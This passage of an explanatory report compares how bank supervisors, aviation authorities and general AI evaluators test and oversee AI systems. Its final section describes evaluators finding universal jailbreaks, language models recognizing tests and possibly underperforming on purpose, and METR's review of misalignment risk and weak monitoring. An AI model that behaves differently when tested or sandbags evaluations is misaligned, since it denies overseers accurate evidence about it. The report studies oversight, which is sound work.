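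The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out actions. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose controls through its own risk management. SR 26-2 still covers conventional machine learning. A bank could therefore have detailed federal guidance on validating its credit-scoring model but none from SR 26-2 on a generative AI assistant that reads the same credit applications.

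Even without the exclusion, the lending assistant would not fit SR 26-2 well. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces "quantitative estimates", and a written summary is not a quantitative estimate. To apply the guidance, a bank would have to treat the summary as part of a larger system that does produce such estimates.

Banks' use of AI remained under some supervision after the April exclusion, which removed generative AI only from the guidance on models. *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, explains that banks had largely managed AI under two frameworks, one for model risk and one for risks from outside suppliers, and that both involve testing before use, monitoring during use, and planning for failure. The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including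 generative and agentic systems.

The article in American Banker supports the exclusion, arguing that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies offered no replacement, so examiners would still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results, while the bank would have no agreed text to prepare from.

In May the OCC published a report on risks to banks. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, says the report warned that AI was making fraud easier and cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. These threats come from outside the bank, so a bank could validate every model it owns without learning how exposed it is to them. Goodwin also took the report as a sign that guidance on managing AI was coming.

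### The OCC's framework for examiners

That guidance arrived on November 4, 2026, when the OCC announced a framework for examiners in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading to anyone who associates the term with machines that surpass humans. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. A bank's ordinary fraud detection system can therefore count. The OCC notes, however, that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the others. (The agency wrote the framework with help from AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.)

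The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". The table's questions are invented examples of how an examiner might apply the components to the lending assistant. Human review and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars but appear only once in the table.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question about the lending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the assistant only draft a refusal, or can it also send one? |
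| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How many applicants would a repeated error affect, and could the bank undo the harm? |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Does the loan officer read the application as well as the summary? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive is accountable for the assistant, and what reports does that person receive? |
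| Resilience | Operational resilience | Can staff process loans if the assistant stops working? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; outside suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge | Who tested the current version, and did that person help to build it? |

#### Risk tiers

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC bases the tiers on the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system to act, and how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

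This resembles the FDA's proposal to rank medical functions by their independence and by the harm a wrong output could cause. A bank might place the lending assistant in a middle tier while it drafts recommendations for an officer who checks the file, but the assistant would belong in a higher tier if the bank let it approve small loans by itself. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors a bank may consider, including whether it could reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, and which other systems depend on the result.

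#### Testing and outside suppliers

The OCC leaves most choices about testing to the bank. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigor, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how much is at stake. A bank can draw on the established principles of model validation but adapt them to systems that give varying answers, change often or come from a supplier. The OCC sets no pass mark for the lending assistant, so an examiner would have to judge from the bank's circumstances whether a 2% rate of serious mistakes was acceptable.

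The OCC's framework covers monitoring of both average performance and rare failures that could do serious harm. A random review would find few of these failures, as with the triage tool's missed emergencies. The bank would do better to search for likely failures, for instance by comparing every debt in a summary with the credit report.

Several components involve a bank's suppliers. A bank may record where each system came from, reconsider privacy when the provider or the model changes, and report to its managers if it depends too heavily on a few providers. Its plans for keeping services running may also cover other people's AI agents, such as a customer's agent that logs in to move money.

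SR 26-2 gives more detail on suppliers, though only for conventional models. It says that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but that a bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results. The version in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* adds that a bank that customizes a supplier's model should document, justify and evaluate its adjustments. For the lending assistant, those adjustments would include its standing instructions and the documents it can search. The bank can test these, but it can't inspect training data that the model developer keeps secret. US agencies can also examine some technology suppliers directly, under a power separate from their supervision of the bank.

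#### How much of the gap it fills

The framework gives examiners a common set of topics for systems that SR 26-2 excludes, but it doesn't supply the missing validation guidance. The OCC created no new expectations for banks, and it does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the lending assistant misjudges borrowers, for example, the bank should manage the result as credit risk.

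Banks will probably study the framework anyway because it contains the topics that examiners may raise, and Morrison Foerster recommends it for that reason. But addressing all 16 components does not guarantee that a bank will satisfy its examiner. All three federal agencies issued SR 26-2, but only the OCC issued the framework, so it does not apply to the examiners whom the Federal Reserve and the FDIC send to other banks.

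### The state examiners' guide

Many of those other banks also have state supervisors. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors brings these supervisors together and has an AI advisory group with members from universities, the financial industry and nonprofit organizations. In September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's announcement, the Conference published a guide for state examiners. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers.

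State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape. Most of these are small, and the OCC supervises the four largest US banks, which have national charters. The guide could therefore affect many more banks than the OCC's framework, though a much smaller share of banking. It may also be more useful to its readers, because a small state agency is unlikely to employ a specialist in language models, and a list of documents to request gives a general examiner somewhere to start. But an examiner who obtains a validation report still needs expertise to judge whether 500 reviewed summaries were enough, or whether the reviewers chose the easy ones.

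### The UK approach

British regulators also leave most validation to banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations in a statement called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It covers most of the same topics as the American guidance, including independent validation.

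The PRA's definition of a model is broader than the one in SR 26-2 because it includes methods with qualitative outputs. The statement, as published in 2023, does not exclude generative AI. A lending assistant that writes text could therefore count as a model, although it would still be difficult to find an outcome to compare its output with. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for how it manages model risk. Under a separate UK regime, regulators can take action against that manager personally.

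The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers. In 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA has set up a live testing program in which its staff work with firms preparing to use AI products. The regulator therefore discusses testing with firms before a product is widely used, which American examiners' guides do not require.

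### Flexible guidance or binding rules

Supporters of flexible guidance point to the differences between banks. The agencies observe in SR 26-2 that similar models can present different risks at different banks. A lending assistant that handles 20 applications a week under an experienced officer doesn't need the same controls as one that handles 20,000. A rule detailed enough for the second bank would waste the first bank's money, and the confusion over annual validation shows that small banks can end up spending that money even when no rule requires it.

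The pace of change is another reason for flexibility. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, while a formal US rule usually requires a published proposal, a comment period and a final decision. By the time a rule specifying tests for today's language models was final, banks might have stopped using those models. There is also still no standard substitute for the back-test, so a regulator that required a particular substitute now could lock in a poor method.

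Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that existing rules already give examiners tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The most important is the power to stop unsafe or unsound practices, because it applies to any technology.

One argument for binding rules is that a clear duty to test models before use would let examiners intervene earlier. An examiner who relies on a broad standard has to show that a particular bank's conduct is dangerous, which is easier after the bank has lost money. Independent validation costs money and can delay a product, so a bank under pressure from competitors has reasons to do less of it. A clear duty would also help banks know what to prepare. American Banker complained that the April exclusion left this unclear.

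Some harms also cost the bank very little. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If the lending assistant misreads the income of self-employed applicants, the bank loses some interest, but the applicants may lose a house or a business. Binding US law covers part of this problem, since lenders may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex and must give refused applicants specific reasons. But self-employment is not a protected ground, and a reason can sound specific even if it is based on an income figure that the assistant got wrong.

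The arguments for flexibility are strongest for the choice of tests, where methods are still changing, and weaker for basic duties that would apply to almost any method. These duties include keeping a list of AI systems, testing important ones before use, having someone independent review the results, and keeping the records. A regulator could require all of these and still let each bank decide how many summaries to review.

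## How do aviation authorities approve software?

Aviation authorities want more evidence about how a company wrote its software than the FDA or the banking agencies do. They approve the installed software as part of a new aircraft design, and the manufacturer has to show which written requirement each part of a program fulfills and who checked the work.

Most manufacturers seek approval for their software by following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA, a US standards organization, published in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the equivalent standard as ED-12C. Manufacturers may propose another method, but few do because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C.

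### How severity sets the level

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. They then assign each program a level from A to E, based on the worst outcome it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that the code matches the design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
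|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
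| D | Minor: a slight increase in workload or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The largest increase is between Levels D and C, where reviewers start to examine the detailed design and the code. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but 12 independent checks.

Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces is normally Level A, while the program that plays films to passengers is usually Level E, even if it has more lines of code. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), software whose failure would be catastrophic is Level A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only Level C on many small private aircraft.

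Authorities also limit catastrophic failures in airliners to about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this rate for pumps and wiring from records of past failures. For software, they rely on the assurance level instead of calculating a rate.

### From requirement to code to test

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning that the crew has forgotten to lower the landing gear. The requirement might be to sound a horn when the gear is up, the aircraft is below 800 feet, and the engines are near idle. Engineers turn this into more detailed requirements, such as how often to read the altimeter, and programmers write code for each one. The developer keeps records that link every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement could do something nobody asked for, so the developer must remove or justify it.

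Testers write their tests and expected results from the requirements, not the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. Any code the tests missed points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

The three kinds of coverage in the table differ in the errors they can expose. If the programmer mistakenly wrote "or" where the requirement has "and", any one of the three conditions would sound the horn. A single test with all three conditions true would run every statement, and the horn would sound as it should. Decision coverage also needs a test in which the horn stays silent, but the faulty program would pass that test too if all three conditions were false.

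Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. For the horn, a tester could start with all three conditions true and then make one false at a time, which takes four tests. The faulty program would fail three of them. This method needs about one more test than there are conditions. A decision with ten conditions therefore takes about 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

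In an independent check, someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, verifies the work. The checker may work for the same company, as a bank's validators do. The authority, or people acting for it, typically reviews a project at four stages: the plans, the development, the verification and the final result.

None of these steps guarantees that the original requirement was right. If 800 feet is too low for a crew to react, a perfectly traced and tested program will sound the horn too late.

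### Why tests alone are not enough

Suppose a program fails in each trial with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The earlier estimate that the triage tool's maker would need 300 emergencies with no misses comes from the same rule.)

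To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours. If the program failed once, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Testing a language model on 1,000 questions without an error shows only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. If mechanics at a repair shop ask it 200 questions a day, it could still give a wrong answer roughly every other day.

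Even the 0.3% bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester asks 50 questions 20 times each, and the model nearly always repeats its first answer, the 1,000 trials amount to little more than 50 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 6%. If all the questions are neatly typed and concern one aircraft type, the shop can learn little from the result about how the model handles other aircraft or hurried questions full of abbreviations. The bound also applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

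Evidence about the development process is also limited, because nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Supporters of this approach can point to decades of airline service in which the software that contributed to accidents mostly did what its requirements specified. This record is good evidence that the approach works for programs engineers write in the traditional way, but much weaker evidence that it works for programs that learn their behavior from data.

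### Why learned models break the chain

An engineer can trace the landing gear warning to a few lines of code. A neural network's code mostly multiplies the inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, which determine nearly all of the network's behavior. There may be millions or billions of them, and nobody can identify which ones fulfill a particular requirement.

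Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning. Testing a runway-recognition program on one photograph might run every statement in it, because the program performs the same calculations on every picture. The coverage report would then show 100%, but the developer would still know nothing about how the program handles snow.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be hard to describe such a system's behavior fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and that a model's behavior can't be separated from its data and training. Its main remedy is "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and training. For the runway program, a company would define the conditions in which the program may operate, show that its pictures cover rain, dusk and snow, and measure performance on pictures kept out of training.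 It would also check that small disturbances, such as a smear on the lens, don't change the answer.

This works best when a company collects its own data for a narrow task. A repair shop that buys access to a frontier model, like the bank with its lending assistant, has to rely on tests of the finished system. Those tests can't establish very low failure rates even for ordinary software.

EASA's 2024 concept paper observes that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to AI based on explicit rules and stored knowledge, whose reasoning an engineer can inspect.

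### EASA's first proposal

On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI specifications for public comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The agency wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety and could later extend to parts of aviation beyond those the Act identifies.

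EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. At Level 0, a system gathers or analyzes information without any link to a decision. A Level 1 system helps a person understand a situation or decide what to do. At Level 2, the system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. (These numbers are separate from the letters in DO-178C. A Level 1 system could still contribute to a catastrophe if a pilot followed bad advice.)

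The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and systems that learn from labeled or unlabeled data. EASA left generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. An assistant built on a large language model is therefore outside the proposal, even if it only gives advice. EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

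NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including the regulation on continuing airworthiness, which governs aircraft maintenance. But on September 10, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or responded to comments on the first, whose consultation closed in March.

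In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that further extends its technical guidance to cover Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems (those whose reasoning nobody can follow) unsuitable. A strict version of this view would exclude today's frontier models, since even their developers can explain only part of what happens inside them. EASA is more flexible and would fit the amount of explanation to the safety and operational context.

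EASA also suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. A general AI evaluator could conceivably do some of that assessment, though the agency doesn't name any.

### The joint standard and FAA policy

Regulations usually leave the engineering detail to an industry standard. The rules on aircraft software, for example, leave it to DO-178C. For machine learning, the intended standard is ARP6983/ED-324, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering society, has been writing since 2019. The committee first examined what such a standard would need, and published its answer as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

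EUROCAE released a mature draft for comment in August 2025, and EASA refers to it in NPA 2025-07. The committee hopes that authorities will accept the finished standard as a means of compliance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE later moved it to the third quarter of that year.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. An authority can test and approve a version of a learned system, but a learning system could behave differently after approval. The FAA favors starting with lower-risk uses, relying on existing safety rules where possible, and adopting standards that industry and authorities develop together. It also wants engineers to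 treat AI as a tool for which people remain responsible.

The roadmap creates no requirements, so a manufacturer that wants to install a learned system has to agree with the FAA on what evidence will suffice for that project. This gives both sides room to adapt, but the next applicant may learn little from the agreement because much of the detail is commercially confidential.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

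The FAA doesn't employ enough engineers to check every document for a new airliner. US law lets it authorize private individuals and companies to do some of this work on its behalf. At a large manufacturer, a unit of employees may review designs, witness tests and decide whether parts of the aircraft comply with the rules. The company pays them, but they represent the FAA when they make those decisions. The FAA supervises the unit and chooses which decisions to keep for itself.

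This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was flawed and Boeing had misjudged how dangerous a false activation would be.

Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Since severity determines how much scrutiny a system receives, a mistake at this step weakened the later checks.

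The Joint Authorities Technical Review was one of several official inquiries into the FAA's part in this. It brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. It found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in close contact, and so knew too little to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS were adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

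The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The FAA's flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not.

The House Transportation Committee was the most critical of delegation. It reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorized representatives knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

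A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, judged the delegation system effective and recommended keeping it, with improvements. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf at large manufacturers and prohibits interference with their work.

The evidence from these inquiries is consistent with letting manufacturers do some of the checks. Their engineers know the aircraft best, and even a much larger FAA would depend on them for information. But the FAA decided what to delegate based on an incomplete account from the company it was supervising. To delegate safely, an authority needs enough experts of its own to question what a company tells it, and the company's employees must be able to report bad news without risking their careers.

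### The maintenance assistant

The maintenance assistant runs on a mechanic's tablet and isn't part of the aircraft, so the shop follows the rules for maintenance and doesn't need to develop the assistant under DO-178C. In the United States, mechanics must follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the FAA, and an authorized person must approve the work before the aircraft flies again. The mechanic and the shop would still be responsible for the work if the assistant gave a wrong answer.

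Under a test EASA suggests, a tool of this kind may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that people can rely on it) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk. DO-178C treats programmers' tools in much the same way.

Suppose the assistant produces a checklist for replacing an engine part, with a tightening value for each bolt and a link to the relevant manual page. A mechanic who opens each page and compares the values has verified them, but if she works straight from the checklist, she is relying on the assistant. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong values. If the assistant leaves out a step, every remaining line may match the manual, and the mechanic will find the error only by reading the whole procedure, by which point the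 assistant has saved her little time.

Aviation rules already require a second person to inspect some critical work. Suppose, using invented figures, that one checklist in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and that the mechanic and the inspector each catch nine out of ten such errors by consulting the manual. If they work independently, they will both miss an error in about one of every 100,000 checklists. A shop that produces 20,000 checklists a year would miss about one error every five years. If both people follow the checklist without consulting the manual, the shop would miss about 20 a year. For this reason, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

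The shop couldn't easily replace those checks with testing. To show that fewer than one checklist in 100,000 contains a dangerous error, it would have to check about 300,000 and find no such error. It would do better to limit what the language model does. The model could find the right procedure, and a conventional program could copy the steps and values word for word from the current manual for that aircraft's serial number. Engineers could trace and test the copying program in the usual way. The model might still choose the wrong procedure, but a mechanic is more likely to notice that than one wrong number.

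The assistant would be Level 1 in EASA's scheme as long as it only gives advice. It would probably move to Level 2 if the shop let it mark inspections as complete or change the maintenance schedule, even with a supervisor watching. EASA expects AI to reach this sector soon. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists support for troubleshooting and visual inspection among the uses in maintenance.

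When software advises pilots, there is less time to check its advice. One finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026 was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says in its description of the system that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That safeguard is stronger during a long cruise than in the last minute before landing, when a pilot may have no time to question a recommendation.

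If the same language model controlled the aircraft's trim or flaps, no mechanic or inspector could catch an error before it took effect. A failure could be catastrophic, so the software would normally be Level A. The manufacturer couldn't trace the model's behavior to requirements or test it for three billion hours, and structural coverage would reveal almost nothing. The manufacturer could add a conventional program that blocks dangerous commands, but approval would then depend mainly on that program, which would itself have to meet the Level A standard.

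## What do general AI evaluators test, and on what authority?

General AI evaluators work out how a model could contribute to serious harm, which the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling, and then test the abilities that each route would need. They do this because a frontier model has no list of written requirements to check it against, as an aviation authority has for a program. To hold a hospital to ransom, for example, attackers have to get into its network, find the patient records and lock them, so a model that can't help with any of these steps adds little to the danger.

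### The main methods

Question sets are the cheapest way to measure what a model knows. WMDP, a public set released in 2024, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. AISI also asks open-ended questions. Another language model grades the answers using criteria from specialists, and AISI calibrates the grader against scores from human experts. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that a novice could act on its answers. The evaluator may also get a low score only because it asked the questions badly. AISI therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

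In an agent task, the model gets software tools and has to carry out a series of actions. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system and the model has to find it. A program can score the result, but failures are hard to interpret. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, a test with one attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time and a test with ten attempts about 35% of the time, but a criminal can make hundreds of attempts. AISI has also found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area doesn't show that the model is harmless in the others.

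A real attack involves a sequence of many such challenges, so evaluators build simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of AISI's ranges imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. If the steps were independent, raising a model's chance of completing each one from 95% to 99% would raise its chance of finishing the attack from about 19% to about 72%. A cyber range shows whether a model can sustain a long attack on that particular network. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model could attack a hospital whose security staff are watching for intruders, unless the evaluator has put defenders into the simulation.

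Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so evaluators also try to defeat these safeguards. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on nearly any forbidden request in a given area. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. The second model's safeguards were stronger, but they still failed. If the experts had found nothing in seven hours, they would have learned only that the safeguards withstood those people for that long.

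Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person do a task compared with existing tools such as internet search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with model access to six points better, so the trial couldn't rule out that access nearly doubled the success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

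#### How much effort a test needs

An evaluator who wants to know what a determined criminal could do with a model has to get the best possible performance out of it. AISI tries different prompts, gives the model extra training or software, and gets around its safeguards. It keeps the tasks used for this tuning separate from the test tasks, because a model tuned on the test would look more capable than it is. AISI said in *Early lessons* that it was still far from being able to claim it had found the limit of a model's capabilities.

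A medical or aviation regulator usually needs a different number, the model's failure rate. If the model behind the triage tool recognizes an unusual heart attack in the best of its 20 answers, it has the ability. But a hospital needs to know how many of the other 19 answers would send the patient back to the waiting room.

Thorough testing also takes time, and the sequence AISI planned could last more than a month. It would begin with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one to two weeks of partly manual testing, and possibly to several weeks of expert work and uplift studies. Outside evaluators often have far less time before a release. Schwab and colleagues cite reports that companies allow them days rather than weeks. AISI is still revising its methods. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*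 (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models.

### Which risks come first

The table compares the priorities of AISI and CAISI with the priority risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Model developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. One of the risks is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down.

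| Source of the list | Main risks | Closest match to an error in use |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Chemical and biological misuse; cyberattacks; AI systems that act without human oversight; weak safeguards; effects on people and society | Whether AI advice is safe and beneficial |
| CAISI | Cyberattacks; biological threats; chemical weapons | None listed |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Other risks to public health or safety, if they are large enough |

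Most of these are outside threats or forms of loss of control. None of the three lists includes clinical, credit or flight-related errors as a priority. AISI's interest in advice comes closest, since it could cover what a chatbot tells someone with chest pain. But testing that conversation would reveal little about a triage tool that reads a nurse's notes, and even less about a lending assistant.

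The EU Code could cover more errors in use. Developers who follow it are supposed to look for other systemic risks, and Schwab and colleagues note that the Code's catalog includes major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. A developer might therefore have to consider an update that made triage tools fail in thousands of hospitals at once. If one bank routinely underestimated self-employed applicants, the problem would be too small to count as a systemic risk.

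AISI explained in *Early lessons* that it concentrated on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, on areas such as national security where a government has special knowledge, and on work that would not duplicate others' work. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, though the last reason holds only if someone else is testing for the errors AISI leaves out. When the institute took its present name, the government said the institute would not focus on bias, one of the main concerns about AI in lending.

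### Models that recognize a test

General evaluators have had to learn to detect when a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Domain regulators rarely have this skill, although the problem is older than language models. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

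Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could find it in the code. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone writing such software, because it learns from large amounts of text, some of which describes AI tests. Tests also often look artificial. The names may be too neat, or the first file the model opens may contain a password left by a stranger. A model that picks up on such signs may behave more cautiously than it would in actual use. It could also perform below its ability, and AISI raised the related concern that someone might manipulate a system into failing particular tests.

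Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They can also compare its behavior on obvious tests with its behavior on realistic versions of the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests in obvious tests but only 95% of 1,000 realistic ones. The four-point gap is about five times its standard error, so chance alone would very rarely produce it. The evaluator would still need to check that the realistic requests weren't simply more persuasive.

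A more direct method is to examine the model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal patterns associated with the model suspecting it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Such experiments require specialists and access to the model's internal workings, and a device regulator reviewing a triage company's submission typically has neither.

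The shadow deployments that the FDA has suggested give regulators one useful defense. Because the product receives real notes from a working clinic, the model has few clues that it is being tested. A general evaluator can't test a model's behavior during a cyberattack in the same way, because that would require a real attack.

### How far METR could go in reviewing Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a Berkeley research institute, reviewed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment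 training.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

A simple calculation shows why that second doubt matters so much. Suppose a review would find low risk 90% of the time if the risk really were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. Someone who began with even odds and then read a finding of low risk should raise the probability of low risk only from 50% to 60%. If the review would miss a high risk just 5% of the time, the same finding would raise the probability to about 95%. (These figures are invented, and METR gave no such error rates.)

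METR's agreement rests on the models' limited abilities, so it applies only to the models of July 2026, and a more capable successor would need a new judgment. Evidence that the safeguards worked would have applied better to later models, at least those with similar safeguards.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could offer an informed opinion, but no regulator had to act on it, and Anthropic did not need METR's approval to release a model.

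### Legal authority in the UK and the EU

AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit, according to Schwab and colleagues. Like METR, it can publish a finding but can't compel a developer to change a model in response.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has statutory powers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers must evaluate such models, including with adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce a risk, and the Act provides for fines.

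Developers do most of the testing, and Schwab and colleagues observe that the detailed rules do not require an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice sets out how to test, but it binds only the companies that sign it. European standards bodies have not yet produced a formal standard for these models that developers could follow to be legally presumed compliant.

The AI Office also sought outside help with five kinds of systemic risk, and METR has a contract to help with the office's methods for assessing one of them, loss of control. Through that work, METR's tests could inform a body with power over the developer, which METR's review of Anthropic could not do by itself.

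### The US review process

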